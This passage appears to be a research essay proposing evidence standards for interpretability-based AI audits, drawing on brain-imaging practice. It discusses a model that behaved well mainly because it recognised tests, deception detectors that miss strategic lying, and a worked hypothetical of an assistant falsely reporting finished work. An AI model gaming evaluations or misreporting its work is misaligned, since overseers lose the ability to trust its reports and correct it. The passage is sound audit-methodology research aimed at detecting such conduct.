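Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims into which they had deliberately introduced flaws, for example by taking patients and healthy volunteers mostly from different scanning sites. The system accepted at most 3 percent of them. The alternatives, which included language models acting as judges, accepted between 23 and 38 percent, and the judges accepted findings distorted by site differences even when they were shown evidence of the distortion. This supports enforcing rules over offering advice, but the comparison favors the system because most of the flaws violated the same conditions that its rules check. The system's strictness also led it to withhold at least 39 percent of the claims that the literature supports.

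### What a fixed pipeline hides

Requiring everyone to use the same procedure stops researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. But if all 70 teams had used one pipeline, they would have agreed on all nine hypotheses, and readers would not have learned that five of the answers depended on the choice of pipeline. Agreement between two studies of the same cleaned dataset is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both studies contain any errors the cleaning left or introduced.

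One remedy is to publish results from many pipelines. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) processed scans of 1,080 people from the Human Connectome Project with 24 typical pipelines. They released the resulting maps for five comparisons of movements, both for individuals and for 1,000 groups of 50. Anyone can now measure how much the choice of pipeline changes a result for the same scans. The maps come from task experiments, so they do not show how ICA networks would change if the project had cleaned its resting scans differently.

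Researchers can also combine the results of many pipelines. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* does this with maps from 55 of the 70 teams. This approach assumes that every pipeline is valid. If most of them share a mistake, as cluster tests with a lenient threshold did, the combined result will contain it.

The system of Wei, Zhu and colleagues combines the two ideas by fixing the main analysis in advance and then requiring at least 60 percent of the reasonable alternatives to give a consistent result. A 60 percent rule applied to the 70 teams' answers would have accepted one of the nine hypotheses. The outcome still depends on who decides which alternatives are reasonable, because a researcher who lists only close variants of the main analysis will nearly always find agreement.

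## Which practices should be required before a decomposition counts as audit evidence?

The COBIDAS checklist lists the ICA choices that brain-imaging researchers should report but sets almost no minimum standard for those choices. Auditors of AI models could reasonably set stricter rules, because they can repeat a decomposition and intervene on its features far more easily than a neuroscientist can. The strictness should depend on the claim. A lead for human review needs the least support, a finding that the model represented X needs more, and a finding of no sign of X needs the most.

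### Proposals from 2026

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes an online platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and where the community turns recurring lessons into short guidelines. Its example guidelines for SAEs include measuring recall, checking that features return in several training runs, and running the method on null baselines. The paper sets no numerical thresholds, and the platform does not yet have the active users it would need.

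In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate SAEs as failing on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards.

One of their examples is a program that must choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the program chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training text is a man, no example from that text can show whether the neuron tracks the profession or the gender. Similarly, the passages that activate a feature most strongly can fit more than one label.

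In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require authors to list each safety claim, the exact version of the model tested and the material needed to check the result. Authors would normally publish this material, but a confidential panel would examine it if publication were dangerous. If confidential review were also impossible, the claim could appear as context but could not support a conclusion such as "below the risk threshold".

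They use Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside institutes published evaluations, yet third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. A conference rule would not apply to system cards, where most audit findings appear, but auditors can adopt its principle of narrowing a claim until the available evidence supports it.

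### Choosing features before reading the transcripts

An auditor who picks the most striking feature in a suspicious transcript, then cites its activity in that transcript as evidence, repeats the circular analysis that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in brain imaging. Auditors can avoid this by writing a dated list of features and thresholds before they analyze the transcript, which takes almost no effort.

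Such a list could prevent auditors from using features that nobody anticipated, and SAEs are best at finding the unexpected. Auditors can avoid this problem by exploring one set of transcripts and testing what they find on another. If there is only one suspicious episode of its kind, the developer can often rerun the task to get more transcripts. This rule should apply to every finding except leads for human review, which don't need it because a reviewer will read the transcript anyway.

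### Reporting the dictionary size and checking others

COBIDAS requires authors to report the number of components, and the Human Connectome Project publishes results at six model orders. Auditors should state an SAE's dictionary size even when a finding is only a lead, since this takes one line. Training a few smaller dictionaries as well adds comparatively little compute.

No dictionary size is correct, so when two sizes give different results, the auditor cannot tell from the disagreement which one is misleading, and the conclusion depends on which size the auditor chose. To claim that the model represented X, the auditor should find the closest features in at least one smaller and one larger dictionary and check whether they are active on the same passage. To claim that there is no sign of X, the auditor should search all the available dictionaries, because each may contain features that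 the others lack. In both cases, the report must include every size the auditor tried, because otherwise the auditor could report only the most convenient one.

### Retraining and reporting reappearance rates

ICASSO made rerunning the decomposition routine in brain imaging, though it was never compulsory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that SAE researchers report stability across random seeds alongside reconstruction error. It also treats a finding as stronger evidence if it holds across several types of SAE.

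Training an SAE 20 times takes 20 times as much compute as training it once, but that may still be a small amount for a developer. On average, each SAE in Gemma Scope took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, or less. Training SAEs for the largest current models takes more compute, as does training the models themselves.

Stability is a poor guide to whether a feature is valid, because artifacts such as those from large veins can be stable and valid features can be unstable. A low reappearance rate therefore does not refute a finding, but the auditor may only be able to make a claim about a subspace that all the SAEs share.

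An auditor who uses a feature only as a lead need not retrain the SAE. For a claim that the model represented X, five retrainings seem a sensible minimum, and 20 are better if the finding is central to the audit. The report should state how many of the retrained SAEs each cited feature reappears in, instead of just calling the feature "stable". For a claim that there was no sign of X, retraining serves to widen the search, so the auditor should search every retrained SAE but need not calculate reappearance rates.

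### Measuring labels on cases with known answers

FIX was tested on held-out people, with separate figures for how much signal it kept and how many artifacts it removed. Feature labels need two similar numbers, recall and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases in which the feature is active). Precision alone can mislead because it falls as the behavior becomes rarer. A feature that is active in 90 percent of deceptive transcripts and 2 percent of honest ones has a precision of 98 percent if half the transcripts are deceptive, but only about 4 percent if one in 1,000 is deceptive.

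The number of cases needed is manageable. By the same arithmetic as for retraining, detecting all of 29 independent planted cases supports a recall of at least 90 percent, and 299 ordinary transcripts without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. The cases should resemble the material under audit, because a feature found in one kind of text may not work in another. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which a refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

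Planted deceptions may be easier to detect than real ones, and nobody has a reliable collection of real ones. Error rates measured on planted deceptions are therefore limited evidence about real ones, but an auditor is worse off with no error rates at all. To claim that the model represented X, an auditor needs to show a low false-alarm rate, including on near misses such as innocent discussion of X. To claim that there was no sign of X, the auditor needs to show high recall for each kind of X separately, because a feature can have high average recall and still miss one kind every time.

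### Running null controls

The dead salmon study made null controls famous in brain imaging, and Majeed and Avison included one in their method for estimating the number of components. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on standard tests, which is a strong reason to use null controls with SAEs too.

Before claiming that a model represented X, auditors should always run the controls that take little compute, which are shuffling labels and substituting features of similar frequency. Randomizing the model takes much more compute, because a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 randomized copies, each with its own SAE, and beating a random network proves little. Auditors should still add this control when the feature might only be responding to particular words in the input. Null controls do little to support a claim that there is no sign of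 X. For that claim, auditors need to test the method on cases where X is present.

### Testing causes with matched controls

The nearest precedent in brain imaging is a comparison between tasks that differ in one respect. For interventions on a model, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three measurements. Necessity is the share of a behavior that disappears when the researcher removes a feature. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher replaces everything else with reference values. Specificity compares the effect on the target behavior with the effects on all the behaviors tested:

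specificity = |effect on target| / Σ |effect on each behavior tested, including the target|

If removing a feature lowers the rate of false reports by 18 percentage points, refusals by 6 and coding errors by 12, its specificity to false reports is 18/36, or 0.5. An auditor who left out refusals and coding errors would get 1, so this number means little unless the auditor chose the comparison behaviors in advance.

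How the auditor measures an effect also matters. Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of a model that classifies a patient's symptoms as urgent or not. A study had copied activations from one prompt into another and concluded that certain parts of the model drive the decision, because the probability of "urgent" rose. When the auditors instead measure the probability of "urgent" relative to "non urgent", several of the effects vanish. This can happen if the probability of "urgent" rises from 10 to 20 percent while that of "non urgent" rises from 20 to 40 percent, because "non urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent".

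Causal tests require running the model many times but no new training, so they take relatively little compute. Their main weakness is that a network may have backup pathways that compensate when a researcher removes one part, so a test that finds no effect is weaker evidence than one that finds an effect. Auditors should have to run a causal test, with a control intervention of the same strength, whenever they claim that a representation influenced behavior. They don't need a causal test to claim that the model represented X, but it often helps them choose between rival labels.

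### Comparing features with a simple probe

McKeown and colleagues compared their ICA maps with the maps that ordinary correlation produced, so readers could see what ICA added. For an SAE, the natural comparison is with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights that a researcher fits to labeled examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a harmful prompt. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

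The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a few interpretable features should be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns. The SAE loses information, which explains part of the result. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on held-out prompts of the familiar kind. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it.

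The comparison somewhat favored the probe because the team had used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this discovery, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

Other comparisons had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues also mention an experiment by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior, a task closer to what auditors need.

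A probe cannot find a problem nobody has thought of, because it requires labeled examples. But auditors who measure a label's recall already have such examples, and fitting a probe to some of them takes little extra work. For any claim beyond a lead, they should report the probe's results next to the feature's. To claim that they found no sign of X, they should use the probe or the feature, whichever detects more of the known cases, or both.

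### Judging methods by what they accomplish

The DeepMind results helped change how Neel Nanda's team works. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but said they perform worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows the concept. Nanda argues that researchers should judge a method by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful.

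Nanda's favorite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on existing tests, but it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction by contrasting activations from prompts about tests with those from prompts about real use, then subtracted it while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behavior about 8 percent of the time. In this case, SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

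On this view, an auditor might not need most of the practices above. If a tool reliably finds hidden flaws that experimenters have planted, it seems to matter little whether its features reappear in another training run. This is a good argument for tools that produce leads, and testing on planted flaws is also the best available way to support a claim of no sign of X. But success on a proxy task like this is evidence about the whole tool, while a claim that the model represented X may depend on one feature. Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. Smith, Nanda and six colleagues warn in their essay that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by recognizing only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

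### Minimum requirements for each kind of claim

The verdicts give the following minimum requirements.

| Practice | Lead for human review | "The model represented X" | "No sign of X was found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary size | Report it | Check a smaller and a larger one | Search all available sizes |
| Retraining | No | At least 5 times, with a count per feature | Search every retrained SAE |
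| Label accuracy | Share of flags that proved useful | False-alarm rate and recall, including near misses | Recall for each kind of X |
| Null controls | No | Shuffled labels and similar features | Planted cases instead |
| Causal test | No | If the claim is about behavior | No |
| Linear probe | No | Report it alongside the feature | Use it in the search |

A claim that there is no sign of X requires fewer kinds of test, but the auditor has to build realistic examples of every kind of X the claim covers.

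### An invented finding, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI assistant to move 50 database tables to a new system. The assistant moves 40 and reports that it moved all 50. One of the 65,536 features in an SAE is labeled "deception", and it is active as the model writes the report. The auditors draft two findings: that the model represented its report as deceptive, and that 1,000 other transcripts contain no sign of knowingly false reports.

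The auditors noticed the feature because its activity exceeded its 99.9th percentile for ordinary transcripts. About 66 of the 65,536 features would exceed theirs in any ordinary transcript. The auditors therefore fix the feature and its threshold, then run the task again. The assistant makes the same false report and the feature is active again. They count only the second run as evidence, because they used the first to find the feature.

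Next they check other dictionary sizes. In a dictionary four times as large, the feature splits into two features, one for unfinished work and one for invented results, and only the first is active in the new run. They also retrain the original SAE 20 times. Eighteen of the new SAEs contain a match, which implies a reappearance rate of at least 72 percent with 95 percent confidence. In 17 of those 18, the matching feature is active during the report.

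To test the label, the auditors create four groups of transcripts.

| What happens in the transcript | Feature active |
|---|---|
| The model reads that work is unfinished and reports it as finished | 48 of 50 |
| The model reads that a test failed and reports that it passed | 12 of 50 |
| A faulty log misleads the model, which makes an honest mistake | 12 of 200 |
| The model truthfully reports unfinished work | 150 of 200 |

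The last row rules out "deception" as a label. The feature seems to track unfinished work, whether or not the model is honest about it. It can still help distinguish a knowingly false report from a mistake. If the auditors gave a 20 percent probability beforehand that the model knew its work was unfinished, the feature's activity raises it to

(0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 80 percent

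If they had started from 5 percent, it would rise to only 46 percent, so the report should state the starting assumption.

The auditors then run the null controls. Of 999 other features that are active about equally often, four separate the false reports about unfinished work from the honest mistakes at least as well as the tested feature, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The auditors also test a randomized copy of the model, because the accurate and faulty logs contain different words and even a random network might tell them apart. The copy's best feature detects only 9 of the 50 false reports at the same false-alarm rate.

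For the causal test, the auditors had the model write its report 500 times under each condition. It falsely claimed to have finished in 40 percent of normal runs and 55 percent of runs with the feature suppressed. The rate was 41 percent when they removed a random direction of the same strength, and 42 percent when they suppressed another feature that is active about equally often. Suppressing a deception feature should have lowered the rate. The increase makes sense if the feature represents that work is unfinished, since a model without that information would be more likely to say it had finished.

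The second draft finding depends on recall. Reviewers read every transcript that the feature flags among the other 1,000 and find no false reports. If d is the feature's recall and r is the true share of transcripts with a knowingly false report, the highest r compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − d·r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

For unfinished work, d is 0.96 and r could be up to about 0.3 percent. For invented test results, d is only 0.24 and r could be up to about 1.2 percent. A linear probe detects 98 percent of new planted cases of unfinished work and 90 percent of new planted cases of invented test results. When reviewers also find no cases in the transcripts that the probe flags, the upper limit on r is about 0.3 percent for both.

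| After this step | Permitted finding about the report | Permitted finding about the other 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| First look | A lead for reviewers | None, because recall is unknown |
| New run, other sizes and retraining | A recurring feature was active, with an uncertain label | None |
| Label test and null controls | The model probably represented the work as unfinished while reporting it as finished | At most 0.3 percent contain a false report about unfinished work, and at most 1.2 percent an invented test result |
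| Causal test | This information also influences what the model reports | Unchanged |
| Linear probe | Unchanged if the probe agrees | At most 0.3 percent for each kind, if real cases resemble the planted ones |

The auditors' revised finding is more useful than the one in their draft. They can no longer say that the model represented its report as deceptive, but they have good evidence that it had the correct information and wrote something else.

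### What official rules ask for

Lan and colleagues reviewed several regulations and found that they specify what an explanation must achieve but not which method to use. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told lenders that if they refuse credit because of someone's spending, they must name the specific behavior. A developer could try to meet either requirement with SAE features, but neither specifies how accurate a feature's label has to be.

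The most relevant European rules cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models with standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice for these developers, says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, with an exception if a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules, for example by requesting access to a model, began on August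 2, 2026.

"State of the art" could come to include practices such as retraining an SAE or measuring the accuracy of its labels, but only if researchers first agree that a competent audit needs them. Outside evaluators can ask for such evidence sooner, without waiting for a regulator. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published its original and updated reviews. A reviewer in that position could ask for reappearance counts and false-alarm rates.

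### Objections to requiring these practices

A successful causal test makes retraining the SAE unnecessary if the auditor claims only that an intervention had an effect. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior with a direction that came from contrasting prompts, so there was no SAE to retrain. But a causal test does not show that a feature is one of the model's own units, because many directions can change the same behavior. An auditor needs a matched control to claim that "subtracting this direction raised the rate of misconduct," and also needs to know whether other SAEs contain the feature before claiming that "the model represented X, as this feature shows."

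The compute needed for retraining is a more serious objection for very large dictionaries. A developer can reduce it by retraining at a smaller size where the cited feature still appears. Training twenty SAEs, each a sixteenth the size of the original, would take about 1.25 times the original's training compute, though the reappearance rate would apply only to the smaller size. If even this takes too much compute, the developer can still publish the finding as a lead.

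Outsiders usually can't retrain a decomposition because they can't access the model's activations. But they could choose the features, random seeds and test cases, and let the developer run the analysis. A confidential panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could then check a sample of the results. Few people are qualified to serve on such a panel, though, and many of them have ties to the developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the previous five years, and would begin with at most five papers per conference.

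Checklists can also create false confidence, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The risk is greatest when an auditor can satisfy an item by ticking a box. Readers can judge a finding if the auditor reports that "the feature returned in 3 of 20 retrainings", but they learn little from "we retrained the SAE". Numerical thresholds would bring back part of the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that cut-offs for its own measures may lack a theoretical basis, and ICASSO's 0.8 shows how easily such a number becomes a convention. Requiring auditors to publish the numbers, without a universal pass mark, avoids this but leaves more to the reader's judgment.

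Finally, developers are replacing SAEs with activation verbalizers, tools that translate activations into text, so detailed rules for SAEs could soon be obsolete. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as steering have lasted even as techniques changed. Most of the practices here also apply to the newer tools. A verbalizer has no dictionary size, but a developer can train a second one from a different starting point and check whether it produces the same description of a passage. Auditors can measure its errors on planted cases, run it on a randomized model and compare it with a probe. If regulators base the rules on the claim a developer makes, they will not have to rewrite them each time the tool changes.
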